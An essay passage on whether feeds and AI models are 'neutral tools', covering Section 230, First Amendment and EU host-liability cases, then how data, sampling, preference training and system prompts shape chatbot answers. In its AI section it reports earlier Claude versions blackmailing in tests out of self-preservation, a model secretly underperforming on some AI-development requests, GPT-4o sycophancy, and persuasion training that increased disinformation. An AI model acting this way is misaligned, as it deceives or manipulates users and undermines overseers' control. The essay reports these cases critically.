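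The defence doesn't establish value neutrality either. People who think tools can embody values will say that a feed with many settings expresses a belief that people should decide for themselves. That belief is attractive, but it doesn't answer every complaint. A Rohingya family in Myanmar can set up its own feed however it likes and still have neighbours who choose one full of rumours about the Rohingya.

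## What do courts mean when they call an algorithm neutral?

Neutrality usually comes up when judges decide whether a company is liable for what its users posted, or whether a state may restrict how the company ranks those posts. Judges seldom have to decide whether a feed is neutral in general. Calling the algorithm neutral usually helps a company that is sued over users' posts, but it usually hurts a company that claims its feed is free speech.

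### Section 230 and "neutral tools"

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for a defamatory message on one of its bulletin boards. Prodigy had promised family-friendly boards and removed some posts, so the judge treated it as a publisher, like a newspaper. The ruling made it safer for a service to remove nothing. Congress disliked this result and in 1996 passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. A service could now delete some posts without becoming liable for the rest.

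Congress therefore didn't require services to be neutral, and Section 230 doesn't mention neutrality. Judges introduced the idea because the immunity covers only information provided by "another". A company that helps to create unlawful material can't say that it came entirely from someone else. (Chatbots, which write their own answers, raise a harder version of this problem.)

The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Roommates.com required people looking for a room or a lodger to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Users chose their preferences from menus, and the site used the answers to decide who saw which listings. The court held that the company had no immunity for this system, because it had written the questions that allegedly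 broke housing law.

The site also had a blank box for comments, where some people wrote that they wanted only housemates of a particular race or religion. The company was immune for those remarks, since users decided what to put in the box. The judges compared neutral tools with an ordinary search engine. Somebody can use one to look for a "white roommate", but the search engine doesn't thereby contribute to the discrimination. (Roommates.com eventually won the whole case. In 2012 the same court held that housing discrimination law doesn't cover the choice of a roommate.)

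In this test, "neutral" means that the tool adds nothing to what makes the content illegal. A tool can pass even if it greatly affects what people write and how many others read it.

The Ninth Circuit applied the test to recommendations in *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). A website called Experience Project let people join groups about shared experiences, recommended other groups and emailed them when someone replied to their posts. Wesley Greer asked on the site about buying heroin, bought some from another user and died because it contained fentanyl. His mother sued the site's owner. The court ruled against her, reasoning that recommendations and notifications help users communicate and are not content in themselves.

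The site's software used machine learning to recommend groups partly on the basis of what people had written, so it was not input neutral. The judges still considered it neutral because it treated a heroin group like any other group. They also called the matching "content neutral" in a 2025 case about the dating app Grindr, which had matched a boy with adult men. That description fitted better because Grindr matched people by distance.

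### Algorithms as infrastructure

The US Supreme Court used similar language in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case that wasn't about Section 230. Relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS material to people likely to be interested in it.

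Justice Thomas, writing for a unanimous court, rejected the claim. He called the algorithms part of the services' infrastructure and "agnostic as to the nature of the content", since they matched any content with any user who was likely to view it. He evidently meant that they gave ISIS no special treatment, not that they ignored what posts said, because he also described them as sorting content partly by information in the content itself. Thomas added that the case might have been different if a platform had consciously chosen to promote a particular terrorist group.

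In Thomas's view, once the algorithms were running, the companies had at most stood back and watched. That is a good reason not to hold them liable for aiding a terrorist attack, which requires knowing and substantial help. A telephone company doesn't aid a crime merely by knowing that some of its customers are criminals. Standing back is a weaker defense in a lawsuit over careless design, where a company may be at fault for seeing its system cause harm and leaving it unchanged.

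On the same day, the Supreme Court sent *Gonzalez v. Google* back to the lower court without deciding whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

### The Rohingya case

The plaintiffs in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* asked for at least $150 billion on behalf of Rohingya people driven from their homes in Myanmar. They said that Meta had given tens of millions of people there access to Facebook by arranging with telephone companies to install it on phones sold in the country, but had employed too few moderators who could handle the resulting posts. People could post in Burmese but could report posts only in English.

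The plaintiffs argued that Facebook was a badly designed product, like a car with faulty brakes. They listed three defects: the likes and comments that rewarded extreme posts, the algorithm that promoted those posts, and the English-only reporting form.

The trial judge had dismissed the case because the plaintiffs sued too late. Nelson, writing for all three appeals judges, upheld the dismissal on a different ground, Section 230. He applied the Ninth Circuit's standard three-part test, which makes a company immune if it runs an online service, the lawsuit treats it as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else provided the information. Both sides agreed that Facebook was an online service.

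In deciding whether the lawsuit treated Meta as a publisher, Nelson relied on earlier rulings that matching users with content is publishing, even when users haven't asked for it. He contrasted the case with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, arguing that it encouraged their sons to drive too fast. The court let them proceed because the danger didn't depend on anything other users had posted, whereas the Rohingya plaintiffs' injuries came about through other people's posts.

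Neutrality mattered in deciding who had provided the information. Nelson compared Facebook with the blank comment box on Roommates.com because both gave people somewhere to write without telling them what to say. He found the system of likes and comments neutral because the plaintiffs hadn't plausibly alleged that the algorithm singled out anti-Rohingya posts, or that Meta had picked out violent people and asked them to post.

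Treating all posts by the same rule is close to input neutrality, although under *Dyroff* the rule may use what posts say. Nelson also noted that the plaintiffs didn't accuse Meta of boosting posts because of its own content preferences, which concerns purpose. He gave no weight to outcomes, reasoning that even if the design encouraged people to write anti-Rohingya posts, it contributed nothing to what made them illegal. On that reasoning, the plaintiffs would have lost even if they had proved that Facebook's ranking multiplied the share of such posts by ten.

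Nelson's treatment of purpose is open to question. According to his own summary, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta had adjusted its algorithms to boost negative posts over neutral or positive ones, so that people would stay longer and see more advertisements. If so, Meta chose its rule to favour a kind of content, though only to make money. That would fail the test of purpose neutrality even if nobody at the company liked negative posts. Nelson seems to have treated a purpose as non-neutral only if the company preferred certain content for its own sake.

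The judges in *Roommates.com* had also warned websites not to encourage illegal content, and the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's rewards did that. Nelson answered that the rewards came from other users and that Facebook gave no guidance about what to write. This is true, but people can respond to an incentive without guidance. A newspaper that paid its reporters by the number of angry letters their articles drew would probably print more lies, even if it never asked for them.

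The complaint about reporting tools might have succeeded, but Nelson's panel refused to consider it because the plaintiffs' lawyers had mentioned it only once in their opening brief and had not defended it against Meta's Section 230 argument. On 3 November, another Ninth Circuit panel, in *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), let a woman who had sued over sex trafficking on Instagram pursue a similar complaint. The judges explained that better reporting tools wouldn't necessarily require Meta to monitor what people post. But they dismissed her claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected traffickers with vulnerable users. The decision isn't binding on later panels.

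The Rohingya plaintiffs asked for a rehearing by eleven of the circuit's judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Curley (2026) reported in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* that Meta had opposed the request by early June. The November panel cited the April decision without mentioning any rehearing. Even a win on Section 230 might not save the lawsuit because, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the panel left the trial judge's ruling on lateness untouched.

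### Judges who disagree with their own precedent

All three judges in the Rohingya case thought earlier decisions had interpreted Section 230 too broadly. They followed those decisions, which only a larger panel or the Supreme Court can overrule, but they wrote separately to say what they would prefer.

Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit publishing to traditional activities, such as deciding whether to print, withdraw or alter something. In her view, a company that recommends a post or introduces two users goes beyond that and is more like a "direct marketer, matchmaker, or recruiter". She also argues that every recommendation carries a message from the company. When a website tells someone, in effect, that he will like a post, the website provides that message, even though somebody else wrote the post.

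In Berzon's view, neutrality hardly matters. She would apply the same rule to a recommendation whether it came from an employee, a formula that treats everyone alike or a model trained on one person's habits. Under that rule, the Rohingya plaintiffs could have got past Section 230 without proving that Meta preferred any kind of post.

Nelson starts from what "publisher" meant when Congress used the word in Section 230. In defamation law, a newspaper could be liable for a libel even if it didn't know the story was false, while a bookshop, as a distributor, was liable only if it knew or should have known about the libel in a book. Nelson thinks Section 230 protects companies from a publisher's liability, and that courts were wrong to protect them from a distributor's liability too. He also doubts that a lawsuit over product design treats a company as a publisher.

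Nelson would let people sue over some recommendation algorithms, but he thought the Rohingya lawsuit was the wrong case for changing the law. He described Facebook's 2009 algorithm as primitive and not tailored to individual users. He would rather wait for a case about a personalised feed, or about a platform that promotes or demotes posts because of its own values, for example by favouring posts that agree with its owner, instead of its users' likely responses. For Nelson, a ranking that is neutral in purpose gives judges less reason to remove immunity.

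Berzon replies that the complaint did describe personalisation, because it alleged that Facebook recommended content based on users' interests. She also sees no reason why a personalised algorithm should be less like a publisher than a general one. Her argument is stronger. Newspapers rank stories for a general audience and a personalised algorithm ranks them for one reader, but that difference doesn't show who is responsible for the ranking.

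Meta might still have avoided liability under either concurrence. Nelson thought the product claims would probably fail because he doubted that Facebook counts as a "product" under California law.

### When "content neutral" describes a law

In US free speech cases under the First Amendment, "content neutral" describes a law. A content-based law restricts speech because of its subject or message, and courts usually strike such laws down. A content-neutral law, such as a limit on how loud concerts may be, is much more likely to survive, but the government must still show that the law serves an important interest without restricting far more speech than necessary.

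The town of Gilbert, Arizona, allowed political signs to be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to an event. A small church that used signs to announce its services sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for it in 2015. An official had to read a sign to know which limit applied, so the rule was content based even though the town had nothing against the church.

The test for laws resembles the test for algorithms in that both focus on input and purpose and give little weight to outcomes. Judges ask whether a law's wording singles out a subject, and whether officials adopted the law because they disagreed with a message, which are roughly questions about input and purpose respectively. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a case about concert volume, the Supreme Court said that a rule can be neutral even if it burdens some speakers more than others.

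But whether a law is neutral is a separate question from whether an algorithm is neutral. A law that limited all personalised feeds, whatever they contained, would look content neutral even if every feed it covered strongly favoured angry posts. A law that required feeds to give each political party equal space would aim at outcome neutrality, but it would be content based because officials would have to sort posts by party to enforce it.

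### Whose speech is a feed?

Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to make platforms treat opinions more equally, after complaints that the companies were silencing conservatives. The Texas law barred large platforms from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they expressed. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued both states.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. She compared them with newspapers. A newspaper that prints other people's articles still expresses itself by selecting them, and a government can't make it print others for balance. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the Florida and Texas laws covered, such as private messages.

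Kagan left open how the First Amendment applies to feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what users do online. Justice Barrett, who agreed with the result, suggested that a feed might not be the company's expression if its algorithm simply showed people whatever it predicted they would like.

Few real feeds belong wholly in this category. X's feed, for example, combines a formula based on predicted responses with filters for gore and spam. A judge could call the formula automatic and the filters expressive, and could classify the feed as a whole either way.

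Two months after *Moody*, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, decided *Anderson v. TikTok*. TikTok's feed had shown a ten-year-old girl videos of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves. She tried it and died. The judges reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression under the First Amendment, it is also the platform's own speech under Section 230. Her mother could therefore sue TikTok for recommending the videos, but not merely for hosting them. The judges suggested that they might have ruled differently if the girl had found a video by searching.

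The outcome didn't depend on whether TikTok's algorithm treated choking videos like any others, though in the Ninth Circuit it probably would have. The November panel there said that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*, so the two circuits still disagree.

California's SB 976 raised the question Kagan had left open. The law bars platforms from giving minors what it calls addictive feeds, meaning personalised streams based on their past behaviour, without a parent's verifiable consent. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day and, from 2027, requires companies to assess whether users are minors, according to The Next Web's *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. The companies behind Facebook, YouTube and TikTok sued, saying the law restricted their own speech.

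Davila refused in August to block it. He reasoned that moderation has a "moral valence" because a company that bars posts encouraging self-harm is judging those posts, while a company that predicts what will keep someone watching is only making a calculation. In Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), Mike Masnick calls this a misreading of *Moody* and says that Davila turned a footnote and Barrett's unanswered question into a rule that recommendations have no protection.

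Davila is right that judgement doesn't always amount to expression. A supermarket that puts sweets by the till has judged what will sell, but customers don't take this as an opinion about sweets. His comparison of the feed to a mirror is weaker, because the company can reverse the order of the recipe and the rumour by changing the weights, even when users behave the same.

Separating blocking from ranking is also difficult. Suppose a company decides that posts about extreme dieting are bad for teenagers. If it deletes them, Davila would treat the decision as expression. If it gives them a tenth of their usual score, it acts on the same judgement, but through the ranking formula. His distinction works only if courts look at *why* a company changed a score, which brings back the purpose test.

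The ruling is preliminary, and Davila said fuller evidence might show that some provisions are unconstitutional. Later in August, he again refused to block the law, Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports. In September, Google, Meta and TikTok asked a federal appeals court to stop California from enforcing it, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

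### Can a company have both protections?

A company might be involved in two lawsuits at once. In the first, a family sues over a false rumour that the company's feed spread, and the company claims immunity because a user wrote the rumour and the algorithm passed it on without regard to what it said. In the second, the company sues a state that has banned engagement ranking, arguing that its feed is a carefully composed product that expresses the company's views about what is worth reading. The family could quote the second argument to challenge the company's claim to immunity.

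Defenders of the companies deny that there is a contradiction. Goldman argues that publishers have always selected and promoted other people's work. Selecting a text can be the publisher's expression while the text remains the author's. If a newspaper prints a reader's letter at the top of the page, the newspaper chose the position, but the opinions are still the reader's. The First Amendment protects the newspaper's choice. If an online service makes the same choice, Section 230 also protects it from liability for the letter.

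Goldman adds that *Moody* never discussed Section 230, so it can't have changed its scope. He says the immunity would cover little more than file storage if every decision about prominence turned a post into the platform's own speech. Congress passed Section 230 to protect services that made choices about content, which supports his view. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) takes the same side. Even Nelson, who wants a narrower law, accepts that whether a feed is speech under the First Amendment is a separate question from whether it is the platform's own content under Section 230.

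This answer is logically sound, but it makes the claim of neutrality unnecessary. Goldman argues that a platform is immune because it publishes what other people wrote, however opinionated its selection. A company that takes this position can claim both protections only if it stops describing its feed as a mere tool. That is awkward in the Ninth Circuit, where judges still ask whether a platform's features are "neutral tools" when deciding whether it helped develop unlawful content.

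Critics can also accept much of Goldman's argument and still distinguish harm caused by content from harm caused by how a platform delivers it. A defamatory letter causes injury through what it says, wherever the newspaper prints it. But if a feed shows a child forty choking videos in an evening, part of the injury may come from the selection and repetition, which no user provided. Goldman would say that these are publishing too. The dispute is then over how much protection Congress meant to give publishers, and the word "neutral" doesn't help settle it.

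For now, a company's legal protection varies by jurisdiction. In the Third Circuit, a personalised feed is the company's own speech, so the company can claim First Amendment protection but has no Section 230 immunity for the recommendations themselves. In California, the Ninth Circuit treats recommendations as publishing other people's content, which is immune, while Davila ruled that engagement ranking is not expression. A New York appeals court accepted both protections in 2025 in the lawsuits over the Buffalo supermarket shooting, as Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) describes. The state's top court upheld the dismissal last month, but for Meta, Google and Reddit it relied on whether the attack was a foreseeable result of their design choices, according to Peltz's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*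 (2026).

A company could also end up with neither First Amendment nor Section 230 protection if a court agreed with Davila that engagement ranking expresses nothing, and with Nelson and Berzon that it isn't traditional publishing.

In August, Meta asked the Supreme Court to stop Nevada's lawsuit over the alleged addictiveness of its services, relying on both the First Amendment and Section 230, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). The same month, in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, appeals judge Nguyen (2026) dismissed Meta's early appeal of rulings that had partly rejected its Section 230 defence. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court saw Section 230 as a defence against liability, which doesn't spare a company from trial.

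### Neutral hosts in the European Union

European judges have used "neutral" more consistently, to describe what a company knows and controls. Under EU law, a company that stores other people's material isn't liable for it if it doesn't know the material is illegal and removes it promptly after finding out. In a 2010 case about Google's advertising, the EU Court of Justice held that this protection covers only neutral hosts, meaning those whose role is technical, automatic and passive, and who neither know about nor control the material.

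In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), L'Oréal complained that people were selling counterfeits and other infringing goods on eBay. The judges held that eBay didn't become active rather than neutral merely by storing offers, setting its terms and taking payment for the service. It would become active if it helped sellers improve the presentation of particular offers or promoted them. A broad reading would make every recommender system active, since recommending an item promotes it.

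The judges took a narrower view in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), where a music producer had sued YouTube over recordings that users uploaded without permission. They held that YouTube didn't gain specific knowledge of illegal uploads just because it automatically indexed videos, offered a search function and recommended videos based on users' profiles or preferences. The Digital Services Act, which replaced the older rules on hosts in 2024, repeats this point in its introductory text.

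The two rulings are compatible if the test is whether the platform's staff paid attention to a particular item. An eBay employee who helps a seller advertise counterfeit perfume has probably looked at the offer. Software that recommends millions of videos doesn't bring any of them to the staff's attention. A front page chosen by an editor would therefore fail the European test, while an engagement ranking would usually pass. As in the American cases, a ranking can pass even if it greatly increases the share of harmful material that users see.

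The Court of Justice has since limited the protection a site can get from being neutral. In *Russmedia*, decided in December 2025, someone had placed an advertisement on a Romanian website that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the operator shared responsibility for her personal data under EU privacy law, and that the legal protection for hosts didn't exempt it from the duties this created. Before publishing, it should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data and checked whether the person placing each one was the person it described. A site can't do this with an input-neutral system, because it has to examine what the advertisements say.

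The European approach would have changed the argument in the Rohingya case. In Europe, a company keeps its protection as a host only while it doesn't know about illegal posts, so a form that lets people report them matters a great deal. Meta could still have argued that its ranking was automatic, but the ranking's neutrality would no longer have protected the company once users had reported a specific call to violence and Facebook had left it up. Facebook's reporting form was in English, though the people in Myanmar best placed to use it read Burmese.

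## Can a general-purpose AI model be a neutral tool?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can do many tasks that nobody listed in advance. The same model can translate a lease, fix a computer program and write a wedding speech. Its makers can therefore argue that it is neutral in a way that a feed is not. A feed needs a standard for ranking posts, while a model that serves whatever purpose its user has seems to need no standard of its own.

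### The generality argument

The argument is strongest as a comparison with computers. A pocket calculator is for arithmetic, but a computer will run any program and has little purpose of its own until someone loads one. Unlike van de Poel and Kroes's sea dike, a computer has no function specific enough to carry a value. The same seems true of a general-purpose model, with the prompt (the text a user types in) as its program.

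The first stage of training supports the comparison to a neutral tool. Developers train the model to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a vast collection of text, and it gets the same credit for a correct guess in a sermon as in a recipe or a manifesto. The finished model will also argue either side of most questions. For example, someone who asks for the best case for a new bypass, and then for the best case against it, will get both.

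In January 2026, the neutral-tool argument was made publicly about Grok, the AI model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok is built into X, where people can ask it to edit a picture by mentioning it in a post. Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) describes many users having it turn other people's photographs into sexual images without permission. An X user called DogeDesigner compared blaming Grok to blaming a pen, writing, "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does," according to *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). Musk replied to that post with a warning to users, and X's safety team said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Tech Policy Press reads the company's response as implying that Grok is a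 neutral tool.

### What the prompt leaves open

A person writing with a pen chooses every word, but someone who types ten words into a model can get five hundred back without having made most of the choices in them. Like the half-empty table of film likes, a prompt is compatible with an enormous number of answers, so something else has to determine which one the model gives. DogeDesigner partly admitted this by adding that what you get depends "a lot" on what you put in.

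The pen comparison still fits part of the Grok case. People got sexual images of a stranger because they asked for them, and the model's contribution doesn't excuse them. The comparison fits other cases badly. Lawfare notes that Google's Gemini once drew Black and Asian Nazis, and that Musk complained about the model's "insane" content. Users had asked for images such as a German soldier from 1943, and the model added the other details. Musk's two reactions are consistent if users are responsible for what they request and developers for what the model adds, but this means accepting that a model, unlike a pen, adds content of its own.

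xAI also kept a kind of control that no pen maker has. On 9 January, Nolan (2026) reported that it had restricted Grok's image generation to paying subscribers, after researchers found the tool producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Tech Policy Press points to another difference. Photoshop leaves the user to publish the picture, whereas Grok's output went straight onto X. Authorities in India and France didn't accept that only users were at fault. According to Gulf News' *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report what it had done, and French officials referred cases to prosecutors. xAI has kept to its position. In July it sued one of its own users over what he had made with Grok, as Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* reports.

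### Where choices about content enter

When someone asks a chatbot whether rent control is a good idea, other people have already made several decisions that will shape the answer.

A model's developer decides which text to collect for training, what to discard as spam or abuse, and which sources to repeat. If tenants' groups wrote more of the collected pages on rent control than economists did, the model will tend to sound more like a tenants' group. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) notes that such skews are often unintentional, though some developers or data suppliers mean to shape the output. The effects can be hard to foresee. Earlier versions of Claude resorted to blackmail in tests. Their maker, Anthropic, traced this to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and says newer models no longer do it, according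 to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then picks one. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to an answer favouring rent control and 40% to one opposing it. If the software draws at random using those probabilities, about 60 people in 100 will get an answer in favour. If it always takes the likeliest option, all 100 will. Real models choose word by word, so the effect is messier. Engineers call the setting that controls this "temperature". It has nothing to do with housing, but changing it can eliminate one view of rent control from the answers.

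**Preferences.** Next, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and developers adjust the first model to score well. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model. In the standard version, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the first answer's lead in score and β is the strength of the penalty.

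If 60% of raters prefer answers in favour of rent control, those answers get a reward that is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The effect on the model depends on β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model. A model that began evenly split will favour rent control 60% of the time if β is 1, and 98% of the time if β is 0.1. The model's slant therefore depends on both the raters' opinions and β, which an engineer presumably chose because it gave good results overall.

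Developers also have models compare responses using written principles. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI. Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish long documents about how their models should behave. Developers might instruct a model to lay out the arguments on contested questions and answer settled ones directly, but someone has to decide whether a question, such as one about rent control, is contested.

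A company that builds a product on a model can give it a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed ahead of whatever the user types. Fisher and colleagues describe Anthropic using system prompts to steer its models away from subjective political questions. A letting agency could just as easily instruct its chatbot to dwell on the drawbacks of rent control, and the tenant using it might never see those instructions.

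**Refusals.** Most developers block some requests entirely, and usually they say so. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 openly passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, but answered some requests for help with building advanced AI with deliberately reduced effectiveness and without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that the undisclosed restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic. After critics said that a tool should either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't, the company decided to make the restriction visible.

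These decisions produce different products. In early 2025, Fisher and colleagues put the same political questions to four models. GPT-4o refused all thirty questions that the researchers considered harmful, while Meta's Llama 3.3 engaged with 30% of them and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with 83%. Asked for opinions on statements drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, GPT-4o usually gave a straight answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints 69% of the time. Newer models have replaced all four, but they were all general-purpose, and neutral tools would have responded to the same questions in the same way.

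Even after the first stage of training, before anyone adds preferences or rules, a model has been shaped by the mixture of text its developer collected. It does less at that point to favour particular answers on purpose, so a defender could claim neutrality for that version alone. But this repeats the separation defence, except that the data is now part of the product.

### Training for approval

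In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the model had started flattering people and endorsing poor ideas, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI said that its changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Users in its trials had seemed to like the new version.

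This closely resembles the problem with the weight on replies. A thumbs-up is a kind of engagement, and somebody had increased its weight. No rule mentioned flattery, but flattery earns approval, so the model produced more of it. While a feed can promote only flattering posts that people have already written, a chatbot can write new flattery for a single reader, where nobody else will see it and object.

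The problem continued after that update. Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People in their experiments still rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. Fisher and colleagues cite other studies that also found people prefer models that reinforce their views. A company that trains a model on ratings will therefore make it sycophantic unless the company works to prevent this.

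In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models (anyone can download their trained parameters), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over audiences and measured what else changed. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each task, the researchers trained the models on 1,024 sources and tested them on 1,024 others. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

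For every source, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty readers with different biographies, who each commented on the pair and picked one. The researchers then trained the model only on the messages the majority chose. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the comments. Majority voting magnifies small preferences. If each reader has a 60% chance of preferring the more exaggerated message, and ties split evenly, the vote will select that message about 81% of the time.

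The trained models became modestly more persuasive. After the second kind of training, Qwen beat its untrained version in 50.5% of comparisons over sales pitches, 53.0% over campaign statements and 57.5% over social media posts. Llama did so in 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. The table shows the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged when it checked each one against its source.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained |
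|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The trained models did worse in nine of the ten comparisons. In one case, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post put the number at 80.

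El and Zou's summary makes the effects sound larger than the table does. Its most striking figure, 188.6% more disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 posts per hundred, while Llama's fell on the same task. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%.

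Which harms increased also depended on the audience. When the simulated people were described by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography, populism and misrepresentation still rose by nearly a fifth on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

Simulated readers may be easier to fool than real ones, who can look things up and punish a false claim. El and Zou tested Llama's product descriptions on people, who chose the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to what the simulation predicted. However, the participants were only choosing between descriptions, so the test didn't measure how buyers react when a claim proves false, such as when a case described as silicone turns out to be another material.

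The rule that selected the winners would pass the tests of input and purpose neutrality, because it kept whatever the audience chose and nobody set out to increase populism. But the outcome was not neutral when measured against the untrained model. One safeguard did work, and it depended on the subject. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task. They found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

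### Who provided the answer?

Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Comparing Grok to a pen is in effect a claim to this protection, because it implies that the user provided the picture and X only hosted it, as X's comparison with uploading also suggests.

Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says that courts have not yet settled whether Section 230 covers features that evaluate, transform or summarise what users post. The few decisions so far depend on what the AI does. In 2024 a federal court in California held that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, in 2024 and this March, the same court thought that AI tools that enhance or revise advertisements might go beyond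 publishing, and treated how much the tools contribute as a question of fact.

The "neutral tools" test from *Roommates.com* depends on whether a service contributed to what makes the material unlawful, so a chatbot would probably pass in some cases and fail in others. If a user tells a chatbot to write a review calling her plumber a convicted fraudster, she supplied the defamatory claim, and the chatbot did little more than a blank comment box would. But if she asks only whether the plumber is reliable and the chatbot invents a fraud conviction, the defamatory claim came from the chatbot.

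The defense that everything a model writes derives from other people's text works when the chatbot repeats a stranger's review word for word. It doesn't work for the invented conviction, which may appear nowhere in the training data, in which case no other person provided it. With a recommender, someone else always wrote the post.

Crowell & Moring advises companies that want immunity to avoid prompts, rewrites and defaults that steer outputs according to content. Few products could follow this literally. For example, a system prompt that tells a chatbot never to accuse named people of crimes steers its output by content, but the plumber would want that instruction. In a follow-up later in August, the firm warned that the more original output a feature produces, the more it risks losing both Section 230 immunity and First Amendment protection.

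### Political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance that December, which relies largely on paperwork from suppliers, such as their acceptable use rules and documents describing the model.

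The word "intentionally" makes the order's standard mainly a test of purpose, which an agency can hardly check by reading a chatbot's answers. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, so its account of neutrality singles out ideas held mostly by one side. Supporters can reply that the models tilted toward that side. Fisher and colleagues cite studies from the same period finding that most models leaned liberal.

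Fisher and colleagues argue that no model could fully comply. They give several reasons:

- The idea of neutrality rests on values of its own, such as tolerance and civility.
- There is no neutral point between left and right, because the moderate position is also a position.
- Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can be sure of an action's consequences or of a decision-maker's real intentions, so nobody can confirm that neutrality has been achieved.

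These reasons are not equally good. The point about moderates applies to a model that always takes the middle view, but not to one that only sets out each side's case. Whether silence favours the stronger side depends on what one compares it with, which is the baseline problem again. Intentions are hard to discover, but historians and courts often manage it. Fisher and colleagues' most persuasive objection is more modest. Models produce answers by chance, so even a model that is balanced on average will give some slanted replies, and a user who asks once sees only one reply.

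They conclude that developers should approximate neutrality and describe eight ways to do so. A model can refuse a question, give related facts without answering it, set out all the reasonable views, or answer and label its bias. Across many conversations, it can answer everyone alike or mirror each user's politics, or its developer can publish its leanings. The eighth way is to let people choose among many models with different biases.

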